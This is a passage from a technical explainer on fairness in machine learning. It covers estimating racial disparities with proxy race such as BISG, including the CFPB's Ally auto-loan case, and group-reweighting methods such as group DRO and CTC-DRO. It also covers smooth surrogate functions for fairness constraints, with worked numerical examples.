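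Although the two estimators erred in opposite directions, the true gap does not always lie between their estimates. In the second lending example, both estimates are above the true gap of 10 points. Evidence from other loans is also mixed. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites studies in which estimated race inflated disparities and others in which it shrank them.

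### The Ally case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department settled a discrimination case against Ally, one of the largest US car finance companies. Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 car dealers, setting a minimum interest rate for each borrower and letting the dealer add a markup, usually of up to 2.5 percentage points. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), the agencies examined more than 800,000 contracts. None recorded the borrower's race, so the agencies used BISG probabilities to compare markups. They found that Black borrowers paid about 0.29 points more than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the CFPB's *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank* page, it agreed to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties.

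The agencies used no membership threshold and, according to the order, put the probabilities directly into their statistical models. Outside researchers took this to mean a regression. Such a regression finds the group rates $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ that best explain each person's outcome as $p_{iA}\beta_A + p_{iB}\beta_B$. In the second lending example, this means solving $0.7\beta_A + 0.3\beta_B = 73\%$ and $0.3\beta_A + 0.7\beta_B = 27\%$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a gap of $46/0.4 = 115$ points, which is impossible because approval rates can differ by at most 100 points. The regression attributes the whole difference between the neighbourhoods to group membership, although most of it comes from income.

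The regression works when approval depends only on group membership. Suppose a third lender approves 70% of A and 30% of B wherever they live. The neighbourhoods then have approval rates of 58% and 42%, and the regression gives $16/0.4 = 40$ percentage points, the true gap.

| Gap in points | Approves by income only | Favours B among neighbours | Approves by group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 10 | 40 |
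| Thresholded, $q = 0.5$ | 100 | 46 | 16 |
| Weighted | 40 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| Regression | 250 | 115 | 40 |

CFPB staff knew about this choice. The House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report hostile to the agency, quotes a 2013 draft memo about another lender, which had argued for weighting. The memo concluded that the CFPB's method "may overestimate racial disparities" and that the lender's "will almost certainly underestimate" them. It added that nobody had enough information to tell which would be closer to the truth. That depends on which assumption holds, since the table shows that each method is exact under an assumption that makes the other badly wrong.

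The critics took their main numbers from Baines and Courchane. Using mortgages with known race, Baines and Courchane found that Black borrowers paid 0.141 points more interest than white borrowers. When they replaced the true race with BISG probabilities, the gap rose to 0.264 points. For Hispanic borrowers it rose from 0.190 to 0.297. They also found that the probabilities overcounted Black applicants by 41%. In draft talking points that the committee obtained, the CFPB's staff replied that mortgage applicants are unrepresentative and that the overcount might be much smaller for car loans. Neither side had car loans with known race, so neither could settle the question. The survey data that Baines and Courchane cite are mixed. In 2012 Black households were 13.0% of all households, and they made 6.0% of financed new-car purchases and 14.4% of financed used-car purchases.

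In another, weaker criticism, the committee staff highlighted one lender's finding that BISG identified only 19 of every 100 Black applicants. That figure depends on sorting people into groups, which the agencies did not do when they measured Ally's markups.

Paying damages, unlike measuring a gap, requires deciding which borrowers get the money. In Baines and Courchane's data on 8.2 million car loans, nearly 6 million borrowers each had less than a 10% chance of being Black, yet their probabilities added up to 92,636 Black borrowers whom nobody could identify. Baines and Courchane recommended excluding anyone below 50% from harm calculations. In the CFPB's mortgage data, that rule would exclude 40% of the applicants who reported being Black, while 27% of the people it included would not be Black.

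A later Chicago Fed article reports disparities in car loan rates even among borrowers with similar credit profiles, though it also has to rely on proxies for race. In April 2026 the CFPB amended its rules to state that the Act does not cover practices that are discriminatory only in effect (discussed in a later section).

### Bounds and corrections

Without further assumptions, an analyst can only narrow the gap to a range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that proxy information generally cannot identify the gap. In the second lending example, the analyst knows that the lender approved 73 people in the high-income neighbourhood, where 70 residents belong to A, and 27 in the low-income one, where 30 do. The number of approvals in A could be between 43 and 97, so the gap could be between −14 and +94 points. In the first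 example, where the lender approved everybody in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, only a gap of 40 points fits the data. Bounds can therefore rule out bad estimates, such as the thresholded estimate of 100 points in the first example and the regression's 115 in the second.

The range becomes much narrower if the analyst assumes a limit on how differently the lender treats neighbours from the two groups. By the covariance formula, the true gap in the second example is 18.4 points plus 0.84 times A's advantage over B among neighbours. If that advantage is between −10 and +10 points, the gap is between 10 and 26.8 points.

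Surnames can provide an estimate of that advantage. BIRDiE, a method developed by McCartan, Fisher and others, compares people who live in the same place but have different surnames. Suppose that surnames give 60 people in the high-income neighbourhood a 90% chance of belonging to A, and give the other 40 people a 40% chance. The second lender approves 71% of the first set and 76% of the second. The approval rate falls by 5 points when the membership probability rises by 50 points, so full membership of A must lower it by 10 points. Adding $0.84 \times (-10)$ to the weighted estimate of 18.4 gives the true gap of 10. With only 100 people, chance variation would hide the 5-point difference, so the method needs large datasets. In a test on North Carolina voter records, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

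The method assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome once race and place are known. A dealer who quotes higher prices to people with foreign-sounding names, whatever their race, would violate this assumption.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, proved that the simple regression is unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and the outcome does not depend on surname or address once race is known. They suggest estimating race from the surname alone, since address so often affects lending directly. This removes the neighbourhood problem but makes the estimates noisier. They also adjust the starting probabilities for income to match the people who apply for loans. In a partly simulated test on 2023 Los Angeles mortgage data, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates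 was 2.2 points with their approach and 10.6 with weighting and standard BISG. The comparison changes both the estimator and the probabilities, so it does not show how much each contributed. All three work for the company Stratyfy, and one also has university posts.

All these corrections need calibrated probabilities, and researchers have recently tried to supply them. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* mentions a method that adjusts BISG to match known totals, which would address the kind of overcount that Baines and Courchane found. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census table of surname frequencies with lists of names typical of each group. It performs as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and it can also work where no such table exists, for example to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

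Another approach, quantification, estimates only how many members a set of people contains. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of a group's members and 10% of everybody else. If it flags 31% of the approved applicants, then 30% of them are members, because $0.8 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 31\%$. Doing the same for the refused applicants gives enough information to calculate the group's approval rate. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) found two methods of this type that estimated gaps precisely while classifying individuals poorly. This helps privacy, because a company could not easily misuse them to infer a particular person's race. However, the simple calculation above works only if the 80% and 10% rates hold among both approved and refused applicants. BISG would be a poor classifier for it, because it misses a larger share of Black applicants as credit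 scores rise, and people with high scores are more likely to be approved.

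## Balancing the training loss across groups

The simplest of the five responses to the zero gradient is to change how much each group's average loss counts during training.

### Three ways to weight the groups

Suppose a lender trains a model on 90 applicants from group A and 10 from group B. Partway through training, the average log loss is 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. Ordinary training minimises the average over all 100 applicants, which is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Lowering A's average loss by 0.1 therefore reduces the overall average nine times as much as lowering B's by 0.1.

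Reweighting by group size removes this imbalance. With $K$ groups and $n_k$ people in group $k$, each member of the group gets a weight of $1/(K n_k)$, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k,$$

where $L_k$ is the average loss in group $k$. In the example this is 0.6, and the two groups count equally. Drawing training examples equally often from each group, known as resampling, has the same effect on average.

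A lender can also add a penalty for the difference between the two losses to the ordinary loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda\,|L_A - L_B|.$$

As long as B's loss is higher, this equals $(0.9 - \lambda)L_A + (0.1 + \lambda)L_B$, so the penalty also moves weight from A to B. With $\lambda = 0.4$, both groups count equally. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight on A is −0.1, so gradient descent raises A's loss. This is one way that levelling down happens, which a later section covers.

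Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_k\ L_k(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Always training on the worst group of the moment can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_k$ and shift the weights gradually towards groups with higher losses:

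$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. After each update, the model takes a gradient step on $\sum_k q_k L_k$.

Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the step size is 1. The losses of 0.3 and 0.9 give $0.5 \times e^{0.3} = 0.675$ for A and $0.5 \times e^{0.9} = 1.230$ for B. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.35 and 0.65. If the losses stayed the same, each update would multiply the ratio of B's weight to A's by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, and ten updates would put 99.8% of the weight on B. Practical step sizes are much smaller. With a step size of 0.001, the same shift would take 10,000 updates.

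Normally group B's loss falls as its weight rises, and weight shifts back to group A once B's loss drops below A's. If B's loss can never drop that far, B ends up with almost all the weight.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that for a linear model with log loss, some fixed set of group weights gives the same result as group DRO. Nobody knows those weights in advance, and for a neural network they may not exist. In a small example they constructed, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0. Weighting groups by inverse size is therefore only a rule of thumb. They compared the methods on three tasks: the bird photographs described earlier, hair colour in CelebA's celebrity photographs, and MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another.

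| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs because it gave too much weight to a rare group and too little to the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

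These groups are combinations of an attribute and a correct label, such as waterbirds on land. Accuracy within such a group is either a true positive rate or one minus a false positive rate, so improving the worst group directly improves one of the rates that equalised odds compares. If the groups were defined by the attribute alone, a group could have a low average loss but a poor true positive rate.

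### Equal loss is not equal performance

All three methods assume that a group with a higher loss is worse served, but this can easily be false. Suppose a model gives nine of ten people in group A a probability of 0.9 for their true outcome, and gives the tenth 0.1. The mean log loss is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.105 + 2.303}{10} = 0.325,$$

and with a threshold of 0.5, one decision in ten is wrong. In group B, the model gives all ten people a probability of 0.7225 for their true outcome. The mean loss is again 0.325, but there are no errors. A loss-gap penalty would be zero here, and group DRO would leave the weights unchanged, despite a 10-point gap in error rates.

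The methods can even favour the wrong group. If the ten people in B each had a probability of 0.6, their mean loss would be 0.511, and group DRO would move weight from A to B even though B has no errors.

Some groups also have outcomes that are harder to predict from the available information. If everyone in a group has a 90% chance of repaying and nothing tells the likely defaulters apart, the average loss cannot reliably fall below 0.325. If the chance is 70%, the limit is 0.611. Group DRO will keep adding weight to the 70% group even when the model already predicts as well as the information allows.

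*STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to label text with codes and sub-codes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss but worsened the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. F1 fell by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. A variant with a different weighting scheme improved both scores by 1.13 points.

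Some losses do not have a meaningful average over people. Researchers who train models to outline organs in medical scans often use the Dice loss, which is based on the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Suppose a model gets 90 pixels right and 10 wrong in one patient, and 5 right and 10 wrong in another. Their Dice scores, which count correct pixels twice, are 0.95 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.72, but pooling the pixels gives 0.90. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a study of heart scans, found that this discrepancy made group DRO unstable, so it used cross-entropy alone.

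### Speech recognition: when long recordings look like hard ones

The problem is acute in speech recognition. A model that transcribes many languages usually does much worse in some than in others, and using group DRO with languages as groups to narrow the gap often backfires. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) showed why in *CTC-DRO*.

Many speech models train with a loss called CTC (connectionist temporal classification). The model divides a recording into short time steps and, at each step, gives a probability to every character and to a blank. One of many possible alignments of the word "cat" to six steps is c, c, blank, a, t, t. The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its symbols at each step. CTC adds up the probabilities of all alignments that produce the correct transcript, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the total.

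Longer recordings tend to have a higher loss because the probability of an alignment is a product with one factor, usually below 1, for each time step. If one alignment dominates and the model gives it a 95% probability at each step, the loss is 5.1 for 100 steps and 15.4 for 300. Longer recordings have more possible alignments, but usually not enough to make up the difference. The loss also varies with the language and the recording conditions.

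Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because it had many long recordings, although it was one of the languages the model recognised best. In one set of six languages, the Spanish recordings averaged 11.1 seconds and had the longest transcripts, while the German ones averaged 4.8 seconds. After ordinary training, the model got about 7% of Spanish characters wrong, compared with 90% or more of Japanese ones.

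Dividing each recording's loss by its length does not solve this. It also shrinks the gradients from long recordings, which contain the most information. In one test, the error rate of the worst language was 60.8% with ordinary training and 86.6% with group DRO. Dividing by the number of time steps raised it to 91.5%, and dividing by the length of the transcript raised it to 170.7%. (The character error rate counts inserted, deleted and substituted characters per character of the true transcript, so it can exceed 100%.)

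Bartelds and colleagues made two changes instead. First, they drew each batch from a single language and filled it with about 50 seconds of audio, so that a batch might hold ten short German recordings or four or five long Spanish ones. They added up the losses in the batch rather than averaging them, and updated the group weights only after sampling every language at least once. Second, they divided the loss in the weight update by the group's current weight plus a constant $\alpha$:

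$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{\eta L_k/(q_k+\alpha)}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j/(q_j+\alpha)}}.$$

A group that already has a large weight now gains less from a high loss. In the lending example, with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.8, where $0.3/(0.2+0.1)$ and $0.9/(0.8+0.1)$ both equal 1 and the update changes nothing. Standard group DRO would continue until B had all the weight. A large $\alpha$ brings back this behaviour, and 0.5 is enough in this example.

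The team tested the method on five sets of six languages from a public benchmark. Each set combined two languages with low error rates, two with high error rates and two in between, chosen at random. Each language had one hour of audio for training and ten minutes for testing. The team fine-tuned two large pretrained speech models, XLS-R and MMS, on each set, and repeated this on the first two sets with all the available audio, for a total of 14 settings.

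Group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 settings and the worst language's error rate in seven of them. The largest of those seven increases was for Cantonese, from 66.9% to 105.4%. CTC-DRO, the new method, gave the worst language a lower error rate than ordinary training in every setting. The largest relative reduction was 47.1%, for Cantonese with the other speech model, from 97.2% to 51.4%. CTC-DRO also lowered the average error rate in 13 settings, by up to 32.9%.

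The results for XLS-R on the fifth set show what happened to each language:

| Character error rate | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.8% | 29.1% | 5.7% |
| Spanish | 7.1% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| English | 9.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| Russian | 10.5% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Hebrew | 33.2% | 46.1% | 38.6% |
| Japanese | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| Average | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% |

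Group DRO helped Japanese, but German errors rose sixfold. During training, its weights swung between almost 0 and almost 1, and for long periods a single language had nearly all the weight. CTC-DRO kept the weights much more even and avoided most of the damage, though Hebrew got worse and Japanese remained unusable.

Both changes were necessary. On this set, removing the length-matched batches raised the worst error rate for XLS-R to 115.2%, and removing the new weight update raised it to 194.2%.

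The smaller gains are less certain. The team repeated the experiment from four random starting points on the two sets that had improved least. On the first set, CTC-DRO reduced the average worst-language error from 76.4% to 58.6% with XLS-R, but only from 58.7% to 56.6% with MMS. On the third set, it made almost no difference with MMS and was slightly worse with XLS-R. The team also chose among six settings of CTC-DRO by the worst language's error on separate development data, which gave it more chances of a good result than ordinary training had. This selection cannot explain the largest gains, since group DRO went through a similar one and still failed.

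### When the model fits the training data perfectly

Group weights matter only if the model can't fit both groups at once. Suppose there are two applicants, one from group A with a true outcome of 1 and one from group B with a true outcome of 0. If a model can only give both the same prediction $c$, the weighted squared error is $w_A(1-c)^2 + w_B c^2$. With weights that sum to 1, this is lowest at $c = w_A$. A model with enough parameters can predict 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second, so both losses are zero whatever the weights.

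Large neural networks can usually fit their training data almost perfectly, even for the worst group. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, networks with standard settings did so under both ordinary training and group DRO. Worst-group accuracy dropped only on new data, where it was 41.1% with either method on the hair colour task.

Many models can fit the same training data perfectly, so the weights could still influence which one training finds. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in important cases they do not. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is the technical name for ordinary training.) The argument starts with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step on the squared error adds multiples of the applicants' feature lists to the parameters, and the weights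 change only the multiples.

Suppose the features of the two applicants are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and all three parameters start at zero. Training can only reach parameters of the form $a(1,0,1) + b(0,1,1)$. Fitting the first applicant requires $2a + b = 1$, and fitting the second requires $a + 2b = 0$. The only solution is $a = 2/3$ and $b = -1/3$, which gives parameters of (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Reweighting changes the path training takes but not the final parameters, so the model's predictions for new applicants also stay the same.

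The proof covers any method whose weights settle at positive values for all examples, including methods such as group DRO that change the weights during training. Zhai and colleagues checked it with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all ended at the same parameters. With the log loss, which never quite reaches zero, the parameters keep growing, but the decision boundary of a linear model still approaches the one farthest from the nearest training examples, regardless of the weights. For squared error, Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks.

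Regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, can give the weights their influence back. One form adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Another, early stopping, ends training before the fit is perfect. Sagawa and colleagues increased the usual penalty of 0.0001 to 1.0 for the birds and 0.1 for hair colour:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
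|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour, standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. It prevents the model from fitting every group, and ordinary training then fits the small group poorly. Group DRO instead lowers accuracy somewhat on other groups. Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. With the strong penalty and group DRO, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest bird group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, the team added $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy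 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A little regularisation is not enough to make these methods differ from ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues proved that a regularised wide network ends up close to the ordinary model if its training error is still close to zero. In their digit experiment, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. They differed only with a penalty of 10, when the model no longer fitted the images perfectly.

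These proofs apply to linear models and extremely wide networks trained for a very long time, conditions that real networks do not match exactly. Experiments on ordinary networks still show a similar pattern. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that importance weights affected an image classifier early in training, but the effect faded as training continued.

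Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit of reweighting. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all four together, and the results were balanced by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn the rare distinctions relative to the common ones grows with the square root of the imbalance, so at a ratio of 10 to 1 the rare distinctions take about three times as long. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size equalise the learning speeds, but training reaches the same final solution with or without them.

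Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a network. This leaves far fewer parameters to adjust, often about as many as there are training examples. Loss weights still have an effect in this case, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose them.

### What recent tests find

Group DRO's large gains on the bird and hair-colour datasets do not carry over reliably to other data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared fairness methods on seven image datasets and tuned ordinary training as carefully as the alternatives. It counted the datasets on which each method improved results for both groups, helped the weaker group at the stronger one's expense, hurt both groups, or widened the gap. GapReg and MCDP add a penalty for disparities between groups to the loss.

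| Method | Both better | Weaker gains, stronger loses | Both worse | Gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| MCDP | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random image distortions | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best result came from RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and ignores groups. It raised performance for both groups, often by less than a point, but the gap between them grew on five of the seven datasets, so it is not a way to equalise them. The penalties did narrow gaps in decisions. On CelebA, GapReg raised the benchmark's equalised-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100, while accuracy fell by about one point.

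Tan and colleagues also found it easier to improve performance on the bird photographs than on datasets with real demographic groups, and they warn against relying on the photographs to judge fairness methods. Even on the photographs, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.5% in their test. They grouped the photographs by background alone, which mixes the rare waterbirds on land with the many landbirds there, so their figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

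Reweighting can also move errors from one group to another. Kamiran and Calders, whose age boundary of 25 appeared earlier, proposed a scheme that gives a person in group $g$ with outcome $y$ the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}.$$

Suppose 8 of the 80 people in the larger group have a disease, and 4 of the 20 in the smaller group do. If group and disease were unrelated, we would expect 2.4 people in the smaller group to have it, so each of the 4 gets a weight of $2.4/4 = 0.6$. Each sick person in the larger group gets a weight of 1.2. In the weighted data, 12% of each group is sick, although the true shares are 10% in the larger group and 20% in the smaller. The smaller group's estimated risk therefore moves much further than the larger group's.

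Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the effect in 3,000 rounds of simulation. When a minority had a disease rate of 13.5% and the majority 10%, the weights reduced the gap in missed cases from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three-quarters of this reduction came from the model missing more cases in the minority, 36.8% instead of 30.7%, or roughly 82 more per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would not notice. The simulated records were accurate, but if doctors underdiagnose a group, its recorded rate may be too low, and the same weights could correct part of the error.

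Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested a classifier of abusive online comments that tends to flag harmless comments mentioning a minority. Both reweighting and group DRO made it better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones that mention an identity. At a threshold of 0.5, however, reweighting narrowed the error gap for three of the seven identities with reported gaps and widened it for four, while group DRO narrowed four and widened three. For comments that mention white people, the gap was 19.9 points with ordinary training, 21.7 with reweighting and 20.5 with group DRO. Only 276 test comments fell into this category, so the differences between methods are within chance variation, but neither method came close to removing the gap.

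Both methods also made the probabilities less reliable. Ordinary training gave none of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims or gay people a probability above 0.99 of being harmful. The fairness methods did so for 1.5% to 4.3%, which a platform deleting comments above that threshold would remove. Human review would not help much after group DRO. With ordinary training, setting aside the 30% of comments the model was least sure about cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, the error rate on the rest rose.

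Group DRO is also hard to tune. It needs the right amount of regularisation, which Sagawa and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods on image data with extremely small minority groups, as is common in medicine. Their validation sets were as imbalanced as the training data and had too few minority cases to choose settings reliably. With ten such cases and a true accuracy of 80%, for example, the standard error is about 13 points, which is larger than most differences between settings. Group DRO also requires a group label for each training example, and the automated tool they used to find the groups worked poorly when the minority was very small.

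## Replacing the hard decision with a smooth function

Balancing the training loss leaves the rates to follow on their own. A more direct approach keeps the rate and replaces only the part of it that has no gradient. In place of the indicator, the lender uses a surrogate, a smooth function $\phi$ of the score. The gap between the groups then becomes a smooth gap,

$$\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\phi(s_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B}\phi(s_i),$$

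where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes. The lender penalises the smooth gap during training or sets a limit on it. For equal opportunity, the averages cover only the people who repaid.

The surrogate-fairness gap is the true gap, computed with hard decisions, minus the smooth gap. If this difference is large, training can close the smooth gap while the true gap remains.

### The functions in use

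Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed the best-known surrogate, the covariance proxy. It is the covariance between group membership and the score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\, s_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$, and $N$ is the number of people. This equals the difference between the groups' mean scores multiplied by $n_A n_B/N^2$, so it amounts to using the linear surrogate $\phi(s) = s$. The attraction is convexity. For a linear model with log loss, a limit on this quantity gives a training problem with a single lowest point and no false ones for gradient descent to get stuck in. Researchers still use it: *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) replaces the gap in selection rates with group mean scores.

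The other common surrogates bend the line towards the shape of a hard decision. The hinge is zero up to a score of −1 and then rises in a straight line. The log-sigmoid is a smooth version of the hinge. The ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval around the threshold and is flat elsewhere. The sigmoid is the logistic curve $\sigma(ws)$, where $w$ controls the steepness. Yao and colleagues call it the general sigmoid when $w$ is adjustable.

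The table applies them to the eight applicants from the first section, whose scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 in group A and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in group B.

| Surrogate | $\phi(s)$ | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Gradient at a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard decision | 1 if $s > 0$, else 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Linear | $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, s+1)$ | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
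| Log-sigmoid | $\log(1+e^s)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Ramp | $\min(\max(0, s+0.5), 1)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, $w=1$ | $\sigma(s)$ | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid, $w=10$ | $\sigma(10s)$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

The linear surrogate misses the gap completely because one very low score in A cancels three moderately high ones. The log-sigmoid also misses it. The two groups' scores are negatives of each other, and $\log(1+e^s) - \log(1+e^{-s}) = s$, so the comparison reduces to the linear one.

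The hinge gap matches the true gap only by coincidence. If the approved applicant in B had scored 5 instead of 3, no decision would change, but the hinge gap would fall from 0.50 to 0. The ramp gap matches because the ramp equals the hard decision for everyone more than 0.5 from the threshold. But all eight applicants are that far away, so the ramp's gradient is zero, just like the hard decision's.

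*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) uses another bounded curve, $\tanh(c \max(0, s))$ with a small constant $c$. It follows the true gap more closely than the linear surrogate does across a family of linear classifiers on artificial data. But the curve is flat below the threshold, so its gradient comes only from people the model already approves.

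### Accuracy against a usable gradient

The two sigmoid rows show that a gentle curve approximates the decision poorly but has a gradient for almost everyone. Making the curve steeper improves the approximation but leaves hardly any gradient away from the threshold.

| Steepness $w$ | Gap | Gradient at a score of 1 | Gradient at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
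| 4 | 0.47 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

For a person at distance $d$ from the threshold, the gradient is largest when the steepness $w$ is about $1.5/d$, which is about 1.5 for someone 1 unit away and 15 for someone 0.1 units away.

A larger penalty weight does not make up for a steep curve. At $w=10$, the weight would have to be over 400 times larger to move an applicant with a score of 1 as fast as it does at $w=1$. Applicants near the threshold would then get a push thousands of times stronger than that applicant's.

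The trade-off is milder in real data, because some people are always close to the threshold. If 1,000 scores are spread evenly between −5 and 5, about 60 people account for 90% of the gradient at $w=10$, compared with more than 500 at $w=1$. That is workable when each training step uses the whole dataset. In a random batch of 100, however, about six people from both groups combined would mostly determine the direction of the model's update.

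With a gentle curve, training can instead stop too early. Suppose the penalty moves the three applicants in A from 1 down to 0.62 and the three in B from −1 up to −0.62. At $w=1$ both groups average 0.50, so the smooth gap is zero and the penalty stops moving the scores, but every decision is unchanged and the true gap is still 50 points. At $w=10$ the smooth gap reaches zero only when these scores are within 0.07 of the threshold, where a small further push would change the decisions.

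If $\phi$ is within $\gamma$ of the hard decision for everyone, each group's average is off by at most $\gamma$, so the true gap is at most the smooth gap plus $2\gamma$. For the eight applicants at $w=1$, $\gamma$ is 0.27 and the bound is 0.66, which is above the true gap of 0.50. Yao and colleagues give a bound of half the smooth gap plus $\gamma$, which is 0.33 here and therefore too low. Their bound holds for a surrogate that runs from −1 to 1, not for a sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1.

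A few people near the threshold add little error to the group's average. The sigmoid is always on the same side of 0.5 as the hard decision, so the two differ by at most 0.5 for any one person, and four such people in a group of 100 can shift the average by at most 2 percentage points. Yao and colleagues use a similar argument to justify a moderate steepness. One person counts for more in a small group, so the guarantee is weaker when one group is much smaller than the other.

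*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which deals with fairness across many small subgroups, gives a version for large populations. It applies the sigmoid to the predicted probability $p$ rather than the score, as $\sigma((p-0.5)/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ means a steeper curve. If no more than a share $L$ of either group falls in each unit of probability within a distance $\delta$ of the threshold, the surrogate-fairness gap is at most

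$$4L\tau\log 2 + 2e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

With $L=2$ (at most 2% of a group per percentage point), $\tau=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 5.6 percentage points, and halving $\tau$ roughly halves this bound.

The paper also proves that averaging the predicted probabilities, which is the same as using a sigmoid of steepness 1 on the score, can misstate the gap between groups by almost any amount. If everyone in A has a probability of 0.51 and everyone in B has 0.49, the true gap is 100 percentage points and the gap in probabilities is 2. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, the true gap is zero and the gap in probabilities is 35. Since averaging can understate or overstate the gap, no constant multiplier can correct the error.

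Steepness settings from different papers are not directly comparable. Near a threshold of 0.5, the probability changes a quarter as fast as the score, so a steepness of 8 on the probability is about the same as 2 on the score.

### People far from the threshold

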